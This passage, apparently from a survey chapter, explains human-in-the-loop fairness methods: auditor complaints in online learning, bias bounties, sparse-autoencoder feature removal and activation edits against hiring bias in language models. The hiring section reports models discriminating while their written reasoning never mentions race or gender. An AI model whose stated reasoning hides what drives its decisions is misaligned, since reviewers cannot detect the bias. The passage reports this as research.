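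This result holds only under strong assumptions. Expected repayment must be a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and the auditor must never miss a violation. The distance between applicants must also be a Mahalanobis distance, which is the straight-line distance after the features are rescaled and combined. People's sense of who is similar may not follow any such formula.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) dropped most of these assumptions in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*. Their auditor names only one pair per round, and the algorithm never tries to learn the distance. Each round works as follows:

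1. The model gives each of k applicants a probability of approval.
2. The auditor names a pair whose probabilities differ by more than their distance plus a tolerance, or reports nothing.
3. If there is a complaint, the program adds C copies of the person with the higher probability, labelled "refuse", and C copies of the other person, labelled "approve".
4. The model learns from these copies together with the applicants' real outcomes.

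Suppose a lender decides on four applicants at a time (k = 4). The model approves a man with a probability of 80 per cent and a woman with the same income and savings with a probability of 50 per cent, because she has a gap in employment. The auditor thinks they deserve the same chance, so their distance is 0, and objects to any difference above 20 points. Those 20 points consist of a 10-point tolerance and a 10-point safety margin (ε = 0.1). The method requires C to be at least (k + 1)/ε, which is 50, so the program adds 100 copies. The table shows the expected number of errors that various models would make on these copies.

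| Man's chance of approval | Woman's chance of approval | Expected errors on the 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| 30% | 30% | 15 + 35 = 50 |
| 50% | 80% | 25 + 10 = 35 |

Closing the gap removes 15 errors, whether the model approves both applicants often or rarely. How often it approves them depends on the real repayment records. But the last row has the fewest errors, so a single complaint pushes the model past equality towards favouring the woman. If it goes too far, the auditor can object to the reverse difference, and the program adds copies with the opposite labels.

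The auditor didn't have to know that the employment gap caused the difference. The gap distinguishes the copies labelled "approve" from those labelled "refuse", so training weakens the penalty for it. FairCaipi's counterexamples change only the applicant's sex, so they would not change that penalty. But an auditor who considers an employment gap a good reason for refusal will not complain.

### What the guarantee is worth

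Bechavod and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with a serious violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T, so the share of bad rounds shrinks towards zero. The model's accuracy also approaches or exceeds that of the best rule that is fair in every round. For the simplest version of the algorithm, which chooses among H candidate rules, the limit on bad rounds is

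(C + k) × √(T × ln H).

With 1,000 candidate rules, the lender in the example has a limit of about 142 × √T violations over T rounds. This exceeds T until T reaches about 20,000, so the guarantee allows a violation in every round for the first 80,000 applicants. After a million rounds, it still allows violations in 14 per cent of them. These are worst-case figures, and a real lender might do much better.

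An earlier version of the proof contained an error. The corrected version also assumes that, in rounds without a violation, the model is no more accurate than the fair rule used for comparison. Otherwise, accuracy gained in those rounds could offset violations in others. Bechavod and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually reasonable, for instance when batches of applicants resemble one another.

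A more practical problem is that the algorithm counts a round as fair whenever the auditor reports no unfair pair. The auditor therefore has to find an unfair pair whenever there is one, among only 6 pairs if there are four applicants but 4,950 if there are a hundred. The rule also covers only people in the same round, so a lender can refuse a woman on Monday and approve a similar man on Tuesday without breaking it. Gillen and colleagues restricted the rule in this way partly so that the algorithm could improve without being bound by its early decisions.

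The tolerance can hide discrimination completely. Suppose the model makes every woman's chance of approval 15 percentage points lower than that of a man in the same position. The auditor in the example objects only to differences above 20 points and so never complains, yet about 1,500 out of 10,000 women are denied a loan because of their sex. Comparing approval rates for women and men with similar finances would reveal this.

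### Whose complaints

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues tested how people use such a system. Their framework lets people give one of four answers about two individuals: treat them the same, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or no constraint. In the trial, they showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked only whether a model should treat the two equally. The students saw each defendant's race, sex, age and criminal record, but not whether the defendant was later arrested again.

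For each student, a program looked for the most accurate model that kept the predictions for each chosen pair close together. Without constraints, the model was wrong about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy very little. For others, the program could do little better than mixing its best model with random guesses. More constraints tended to make the task harder, but even among students who set about 16, the error varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

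Together the students set 1,432 constraints. Jung and colleagues found that a model could keep its full accuracy if it broke the average constraint by about 25 per cent, which they take to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. A developer could therefore set a limit on total violations and let the program select which constraints to break. But the program would break those that conflict most with the recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, as arrest records may be, it could drop the justified complaints first.

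Models that followed the constraints more closely tended to have a smaller difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, though the relationship was much weaker for other pairs of groups. Jung and colleagues measured this on the same records they used for training. They stress that the students were not affected by COMPAS, and suggest that a proper study would ask people who are, such as prison inmates.

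An auditor's own prejudice is harder to deal with. Someone who thinks a Black defendant is more dangerous than a white one with the same record will not regard them as similar. By answering that the white defendant should be treated "at least as well as" the Black one, that person can forbid the model to treat the Black defendant better while leaving it free to treat the Black defendant worse. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the distance itself from people's judgements, assuming that these reflect each person's idea of fairness, but the judgements could equally reflect prejudice.

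*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) calls it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare defendants fairly across racial groups. Instead, it ranks defendants within each group by their COMPAS scores and treats defendants with the same rank in different groups as equals. This avoids relying on a judge's biased comparison, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how members of the two groups compare.

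Another option is a panel of auditors, which *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) proposes because auditors have implicit biases and the people affected may not agree on any single auditor. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of an institution that periodically hires a panel of financial experts, ethicists and others. A panel still needs a rule for combining its members' complaints. If one complaint is enough, a single prejudiced member can change the model, but if most members must agree, they may overrule the only one who understands an applicant's situation. Interviews could help tell prejudice from a considered view. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) combines them with an interface on which people without technical training express their ideas of fairness.

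Complaints can also conflict without anyone being prejudiced. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) examines how far a model's scores must move when a community's standard of fairness changes. In one example, four people's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 12, are 0, 4, 8 and 12. An existing rule allows neighbours on this list to differ by at most 4 points. A new standard lowers this limit to 2 between the first two people and between the last two.

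- Moving everyone by 1 point, to 1, 3, 9 and 11, satisfies the new standard but breaks the old rule, since the middle two are now 6 points apart.
- Satisfying both requires moving someone by 2 points, for instance to 2, 4, 8 and 10.
- If the developer doesn't yet know whether the new standard protects the outer pairs or the middle pair, and wants to be safe either way, someone has to move by 3 points, as in 3, 5, 7 and 9.

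The problem grows with the number of people. For n people, keeping an old standard can multiply the necessary change by up to n/2, and preparing for several possible standards can multiply it by up to n − 1.

Shah also points out a gap that matters more for discrimination. If each community judges only pairs of its own members, a model can score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1 without breaking any constraint.

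### Bias bounties

Complaints about whole groups avoid this gap. Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who find security flaws, and a bias bounty rewards people who find unfairness in a model. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) describe an automatic version in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. A participant submits a rule that defines a group, and a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the current one. The rule is required so that people can't just collect individual mistakes, which every model makes. Some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for any model, so the participant must also submit the better model to prove that improvement is possible.

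The program checks the submission on records that the participant hasn't seen. If the gain is large enough, it merges the two models by using the new one for members of the group and the old one for everyone else. The gain in overall accuracy is

group's share of the population × fall in the group's error.

If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and its error falls from 30 to 20 per cent, total error falls by 1 percentage point. Error cannot fall below zero, so if every accepted submission must cut total error by at least 1 point, the program can accept at most 100. If the model starts with an error of 28 per cent, the limit is 28. The program can only estimate gains from a sample, and allowing for this doubles the general limit to 200. In either case the process must end, which happens when the model is close to the best possible or nobody can find a further improvement.

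Groups overlap, so a new submission about young people could undo an earlier improvement for women. After each merger, the program checks the earlier groups. If one is worse off, the program sends that group's members back to the version that worked best for them. With a 1-point minimum, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population can still end up to 10 points worse off than under its best earlier version. For a group of 1 per cent, the permitted loss is 100 points, so the check guarantees it no protection.

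A group that small could not get a submission accepted anyway, unless its error fell from 100 per cent to zero. Lowering the minimum would help but would require far more data. With 1,000 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires about 690 million held-back records to verify gains of 1 point, and halving the minimum multiplies this by eight. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention a more refined method that would need about a tenth as many in this case.

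They tried a simplified version, without the safeguards against reusing the same test records, in an ethics of algorithms course at the University of Pennsylvania with 83 students in 36 teams. Teams that combined their own ideas about groups with automatic searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone, which is modest evidence that human input helps.

One of the best teams reduced its model's error from 27.96 to 16.68 per cent with 15 accepted submissions. The first two, for men and for women, accounted for 10.98 of the 11.28 percentage points. Together they covered everyone, so the team had essentially replaced a weak model with two better ones. The other 13 submissions gained 0.3 points, and most of them concerned occupations, such as office clerks and estate agents. Only one group, non-white people aged 17 to 24, was defined partly by race, and the model already had an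 error of just 4.5 per cent for them.

### Fewer errors, more discrimination

This kind of bounty rewards accuracy, but a more accurate model can discriminate more. The invented credit model from the first section judged 1,000 applicants, 310 of them recorded as women. Suppose a participant submits a stricter model for women.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy women refused | 30 of 201 (14.9%) | 40 of 201 (19.9%) |
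| Women approved who are bad risks | 40 of 109 (36.7%) | 15 of 109 (13.8%) |
| All errors about women | 70 of 310 (22.6%) | 55 of 310 (17.7%) |
| Women approved | 211 of 310 (68.1%) | 176 of 310 (56.8%) |

Total error falls by 1.5 points, so the program would accept the submission and pay for it. The model's error rate for women is now below the 18.8 per cent rate for men. But the model refuses more creditworthy women than before, and the gap in approval rates between men and women has widened from 11.5 to 22.8 points.

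The program also measures errors against the recorded labels, so if those labels contain a prejudice, a submission that reproduces it more accurately will earn a reward. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for having collected the wrong data. They add that if a group's error stays high despite many attempts, that group probably needs better data, so a bounty can at least show where to collect it.

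Human judges in a bias bounty can consider harms that an error rate misses. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes in a search that ended in November 2024. American organisations ran all of them as contests with a deadline, and the listed prize pools range from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter held the first in 2021, after users complained that its photo-cropping tool was racially biased. Participants had a week to submit a written description of a harm and code that demonstrated it. Some had no expertise in machine learning, and the entries covered many biases besides racial and gender bias.

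Twitter's judges gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. It also noted that the users who had first raised the problem received nothing. The contest carried little risk for Twitter, which had already published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool.

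Kucenko and colleagues want organisers to lower the technical requirements, because these exclude people who can't code. The automatic version requires even more technical skill, since a refused loan applicant would have to submit a working model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface that builds the group rule and the model from examples a person selects, but that person would still need access to other applicants' records to find those examples.

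## Finding and switching off features inside a neural network

Reviewers can also look inside the network. An internal feature is a pattern of activity in a neural network that responds to something a person can name, such as feminine pronouns or words about nursing. If a reviewer can recognise the features that represent gender, a developer can switch them off and keep the rest. This has worked well when the unwanted features were obvious and unrelated to the task, but it has failed when one feature carried both gender and information needed for the task. In the newest work on large language models, a program usually chooses what to remove.

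### Word clouds and crowd workers

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) gave the job to crowd workers. The researchers trained small neural networks that reduce each text to 30 numbers, called features, and add these up with different weights to get a score for each possible label. Each feature responds to certain short phrases, so the researchers could show it as a word cloud, with the phrases that activate it most shown largest.

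Ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the label it suggested, or said it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the program multiplied that feature by zero from then on. It then retrained the final weights on the original data.

A preliminary test on restaurant reviews suggested that people could judge features by their clouds. Disabling the ten features they rated worst raised the network's score slightly, from 0.732 to 0.743, while disabling the ten they rated best lowered it to 0.676. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both labels equally. But with another type of network, disabling the ten features rated in the middle lowered the score more than disabling the ten best, perhaps because the clouds misrepresented what those features did.

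The researchers then tried to reduce gender bias in two tasks. In the first, networks used professional biographies from the web, collected in the Bias in Bios data set, to classify people as surgeons or nurses. They often misclassified female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons. In the second, networks detected abusive messages. Models trained on the data set for this task tend to flag harmless messages that mention women. The researchers told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either label.

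Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured bias by comparing the error rate for all texts with the rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then adding the two differences. If a network flags 20 per cent of all harmless messages, 35 per cent of those about women and 15 per cent of those about men, its bias score is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

| | Before | Workers' choices | One annotator, stricter rule |
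|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon or nurse:** features disabled, of 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 12 |
| Gap in surgeons mistaken for nurses | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Gap in nurses mistaken for surgeons | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Overall score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive or not:** features disabled, of 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Gap in harmless messages flagged | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Gap in abusive messages missed | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
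| Overall score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The workers' choices reduced both gaps for biographies but increased the gap in flagged harmless messages by almost a third. Many features in the abuse networks responded to phrases that were both gendered and abusive, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers saw that these phrases were abusive and kept the features. With 12 other features switched off, the retrained network may have relied more on these mixed features and so flagged even more harmless messages about women. The researchers did not test this explanation.

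They then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word, whatever else it detected. This reduced the gaps on the original data, but the share of harmless messages flagged fell from 0.232 to 0.205, which is within the variation between the three networks they trained. It also made the networks worse at detecting abuse, which is unsurprising because the data set counts sexist messages as abusive, so a detector has to recognise when a message is about women.

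The biography networks also had mixed features, for phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", but removing them did little harm because other features identified nurses well enough. The stricter rule also needed very little judgement. A program could have applied it using the list of gendered words that the researchers already had for measuring the bias.

### Splitting mixed signals

Mixed features are common in neural networks. A neuron is one of the units whose activity a network passes from layer to layer, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A small invented network with two neurons and three topics shows how this can happen:

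| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 1 | 0 |
| Women | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |

Some of the texts that activate neuron 1 are about nursing and others are about women, so a reviewer can't label the neuron with a single topic. A text about a female nurse covers both topics and produces activations of 1.6 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 2. Switching off neuron 1 to remove gender would also remove the evidence of nursing. The remaining 0.8 on neuron 2 would make the text look like one about universities.

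A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that separates such mixtures. It rewrites the activity as a sum of features,

activity ≈ constant + Σ fᵢ × vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the pattern that belongs to feature i (a row of the table) and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × Σ |fᵢ|.

The second term penalises total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each text with few features. The readings of 1.6 and 0.8 could be 1 × nursing + 1 × women, with a total activity of 2, or 1.6 × nursing + 0.8 × universities, with a total of 2.4. Both reconstruct the readings exactly, but the first has the lower penalty. Removing the feature for women then subtracts 0.6 and 0.8, leaving only the pattern for nursing.

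A real autoencoder has to learn both the patterns and their strengths. It doesn't label the patterns, so somebody has to read the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use sparse autoencoders in a method called SHIFT. They tested it on an extreme case of bias. They took only the biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, and trained a classifier to tell the two professions apart using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Profession and gender coincided perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could get every case right from the words "he" and "she" alone.

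Reweighing would be useless here, because this training set has no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions.
2. A person reads the most influential features and judges which are irrelevant to the task.
3. The program sets those features to zero.
4. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

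The program doesn't switch off every feature in turn, which would take too long. It estimates the effect from the slope, which is how fast the classifier's error changes with the feature:

effect of switching off feature i ≈ slope × (0 − fᵢ).

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each extra unit of activity, switching the feature off should raise the error by about 0.6. This rate can change as the activity drops, so Marks and colleagues averaged it over ten points between the current activity and zero.

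This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at texts that strongly activated it and at the words it made the language model more or less likely to produce. They judged 55 irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the second column of the table, a prediction matches gender if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 per cent. The last column covers only male nurses and female professors, and can be calculated from the first two.

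| | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst-off group | Follows gender when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 75.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 8.9% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 6.4% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, without any examples of male nurses. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that developers can turn a person's judgement into a correction that works. When a program instead used gender labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same as with the person's choices, but accuracy for the worst-off group was lower, at 62.9 per cent.

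The autoencoder was essential, because when Marks and colleagues tried the same with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. They also asked people to rate how interpretable the 30 most influential units in this task were. The autoencoder's features averaged 81.5 out of 100, and neurons averaged 36.0. But the raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and a loan officer might find the same lists of words and text fragments much harder to interpret.

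The experiment is weaker evidence for the third premise, that people recognise discrimination. Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal in advance, but they read the features themselves and had built the data set so that gender was the unwanted signal. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who didn't know what to look for often missed unwanted signals in image models.

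Pronouns are also an easy case, since almost everyone would agree that "she" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for career breaks in a credit model would be as hard to judge as the employment gap in the earlier loan example, and SHIFT doesn't help with that judgment.

### Replacing the reader and speeding up the search

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to compare autoencoders, not to make classifiers fairer. They gave Claude five texts that activated each feature, along with the words the feature promoted, and had it score the feature's relation to gender and to several professions from 0 to 4.

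The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted their instructions to Claude until its labels agreed reasonably well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to miss connections, so the researchers counted even a score of 1 as related. Results with and without Claude's judgements had a correlation of 0.81, so in this test the judgements often made little difference to which autoencoder performed best.

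Karvonen and colleagues also found that a classifier's bias depends on how a developer trains it. Their classifiers relied mostly on gender with Pythia, but mostly on profession with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, even though gender and profession coincided in training. One training setting left almost no gender signal to remove, so the researchers changed the setting. For larger models they often reversed the test, removing profession to improve the prediction of gender. A developer should therefore check whether a classifier uses gender before paying people to read its features.

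CircuitLasso speeds up the search for influential features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, train a simple classifier directly on the autoencoder's features by minimising

prediction error + λ × Σ |weight|.

The penalty pushes most weights towards zero. The result resembles the weighted sum for credit in the first section, except that the inputs are internal features instead of income and savings. As in SHIFT, people then read the features with the largest remaining weights and pick out those related to gender by hand.

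On Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion weights, CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the time a person needs to read the selected features. CircuitLasso selected 59 on this model, so at two minutes each the reading would take about two hours, and saving 13 minutes of computing would matter little. The time saved could matter more to a developer who wants to search many models.

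| Gemma-2-9B | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |

Yin and colleagues present the method mainly as a faster one, and it is only slightly more accurate than SHIFT once both classifiers are retrained. Retraining matters more for this model than for Pythia. Without it, both methods nearly removed the link to gender, but the classifiers still got about a fifth of the professions wrong.

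The last row shows a simpler method that doesn't require anyone to read features. In Marks and colleagues' version, people list 20 relevant words, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and the classifier's only input is how closely a biography relates to each word. This method did clearly worse than SHIFT on Pythia, but on Gemma-2-9B it matched retrained CircuitLasso for the worst-off group. If people can say beforehand what should count, they may not need to search the network for features to switch off. Making such a list takes a few minutes for a job title, but a list for creditworthiness would itself be controversial.

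### Bias that returns in realistic hiring

A classifier that chooses between two professions is much simpler than a language model that screens job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran paired tests on such models. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the names to signal a different race or gender. They instructed the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

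In a simple set-up, these instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, or 15 with certain wordings of the anti-bias instruction. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, whose weights are public, rose from 2 points to 11. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta, the owner of Facebook.

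The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. They used a separate set of invented decision scenarios that mention people of different races and genders. For race, a program averaged the model's activity over the texts about white people and over those about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, which the program rescales, and the point halfway between them along that direction is b. Whenever the model reads a CV, the program changes its activity v to

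v − (v · u − b) × u.

Suppose texts about white people average 4 along this direction and texts about Black people average 2. The edit sets every candidate's value to 3 and leaves all other directions unchanged. The program does this for race and gender, at every word and in every layer.

The researchers tried the edit on four models with public weights. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and to no more than 2.5 points in the rest. The edit applies the same operation to every candidate, unlike a lower cut-off for one group. General ability declined little in most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 1.1 points for three of them and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

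The edit also worked on a proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference, although nobody had specified colleges when creating it. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw a college in an explanation had to be told what it indicated. College names can also signal prestige or region, and an edit based only on race would be unlikely to remove those effects.

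In this study, people chose which attributes to protect and prepared the examples, but nobody examined the model's internal features. Black-box paired tests revealed the bias, and a program calculated the edit. The human choices limit what the edit can fix. It covers two racial groups and two genders, and someone would have to think of bias against older or disabled candidates and prepare suitable texts before an edit could remove it.

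The edit also requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer who rents a commercial model can run the paired tests but can't make the edit.

### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

A model sometimes needs to use information about demographic groups. For example, it may have to recognise that a name is usually a woman's to translate a sentence correctly. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether a developer can remove stereotypes from a model while keeping this kind of recognition.

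The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to 400 names and 41 professions. The names have recorded answers, but any consistent answer for a profession is a stereotype. They also asked which level of education each profession requires. A program then selected features in two ways. Attribution picks those with the largest estimated effect on the answer, as in SHIFT. Correlation picks those that tend to be active when a certain group is mentioned. The program switched off the top 100 features in each layer, and no person reviewed the selection.

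To measure bias, Shan and Mueller calculated how far the model's answers P were from a reference R:

KL = Σ P(c) × log [P(c) / R(c)],

where the sum runs over the categories c. For race and gender, the reference is an equal share for each group. For education, it is the actual distribution in American labour statistics.

| Features switched off | Change in stereotyping or education bias | Change in accuracy on names |
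|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | −6.1% (gender) | +0.8% |
| Race of names, by attribution | −34.2% (race) | −2.1% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | Little improvement (race) | −14.5% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% (education) | – |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% (education) | – |

The result for race shows that a developer can remove a good deal of stereotyping and keep nearly all recognition. The improvement for gender was small. If a model calls members of a profession women 80 per cent of the time, a 6.1 per cent reduction in KL would lower that share to about 79 per cent. Most professions did not change, and the improvement came from a few, such as cooks and chief executives.

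Even the successful edit for race, which reduced bias for engineers, developers and sheriffs, increased it for janitors, carpenters and counsellors. Switching off only the features that both methods selected could almost double racial bias.

The worst failure concerned education. After the program removed the features with the most effect, the model defaulted to the most common answer, a bachelor's degree, even for professions that need other qualifications. It assigned all teachers a bachelor's and changed many counsellors' degrees from a master's to a bachelor's. The same edit reduced gender and racial stereotyping by more than 9 per cent each, so a developer who measured only those two would have considered it a success.

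Shan and Mueller also found that most of the highly influential features responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, with no explicit mention of any group. They suggest that the model links such language to ideas about who is competent, and uses it as a proxy. These features are far harder to recognise than the ones Marks and colleagues removed. If Shan and Mueller are right, a reviewer working through a SHIFT-style list would probably have kept them, because technical language looks relevant to a question about engineers.

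### How much of a network people can read

Sparse autoencoders leave part of a network's activity unexplained. The ones Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in its activity. A reviewer can't inspect that part, so discrimination could remain there even after someone has removed every suspicious feature.

A correction may also need repeating when a model is updated. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Llama-2 for the internal connections responsible for gender and nationality bias. Most were in a few layers, which would make a targeted correction possible. But removing them also affected other abilities, such as picking out names in a text and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The important connections also changed when the researchers trained the models further, even on material unrelated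 to bias, so a bank that updates its model every few months could not assume that last year's list of harmful components still applied.

Programs also miss many of the connections inside a network. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 artificial networks whose true internal connections are known. It found an average of 40 per cent of these connections, while the best older method in the comparison found 49 per cent.

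A reviewer may therefore never see some of the ways a model uses gender. A bank would still have to compare the model's decisions for different groups before and after a correction to find out whether it worked.

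## Language models: human ratings and written reasoning

Language models already go through human-in-the-loop training, on a far larger scale than the loan models and classifiers described so far. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that those people prefer. This seems to reduce openly expressed prejudice, but models can still treat people differently because of cues that no rater compared. Many models also produce step-by-step written reasoning, or chain of thought, before an answer. It reveals many of the influences on a decision, but often not that of the applicant's sex, ethnic origin or religion.

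### What raters can see

Training from human preferences usually has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

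In the standard version, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the estimate is 73 per cent. If raters choose A more often than that, training widens the difference between the scores. The third step then maximises

average score − β × distance from the original model.

The second term keeps the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, people don't have to read every answer, and a limited number of their choices can affect everything the language model writes. Developers now also use other language models as raters.

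Raters can readily catch prejudice that is visible in an answer. If they compare two answers and one says women are bad with money, most raters will choose the other, and the model will learn to avoid such remarks.

Suppose a model approves 50 per cent of men and 46 per cent of equally qualified women, and gives a sensible reason each time, so that no single answer looks wrong. The rater compares two answers about the same applicant, never an answer about a woman with one about a similar man. Even a rater who tallied approvals by sex would need about 2,450 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

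The reward model can add its own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid the dialect, or to rate it lower, without any rater intending it.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for a prejudice that raters would find hard to see. The researchers adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so one might begin "I be so happy when I wake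 up" and the other "I am so happy".

The prompt then continued with words such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers measured how likely the model was to complete it with various adjectives. For paired texts, a simple measure of how strongly an adjective x goes with the dialect is the average of

log [ P(x after the dialect text) / P(x after the standard text) ].

If the probability of "lazy" is 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, the result is 0.69. A result of zero means dialect makes no difference.

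Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white Americans in a 1933 study had also chosen to describe African Americans. The models linked the dialect to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist.

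The researchers also gave the models invented trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in dialect and in 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with dialect and 22.8 per cent with standard English. The figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides cases this way.

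Hofmann and colleagues tested whether preference training reduces stereotypes by comparing GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They measured open stereotypes by asking about African Americans directly, and covert ones by changing only the dialect of the text. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger stereotypes.

| | GPT-3, no preference training | GPT-3.5, with preference training | Significant change? |
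|---|---|---|---|
| Open stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |

The adjectives that GPT-3.5 openly linked to African Americans averaged 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), but those it linked to the dialect averaged −1.03. Asking the model what it thought of African Americans would not have revealed the prejudice.

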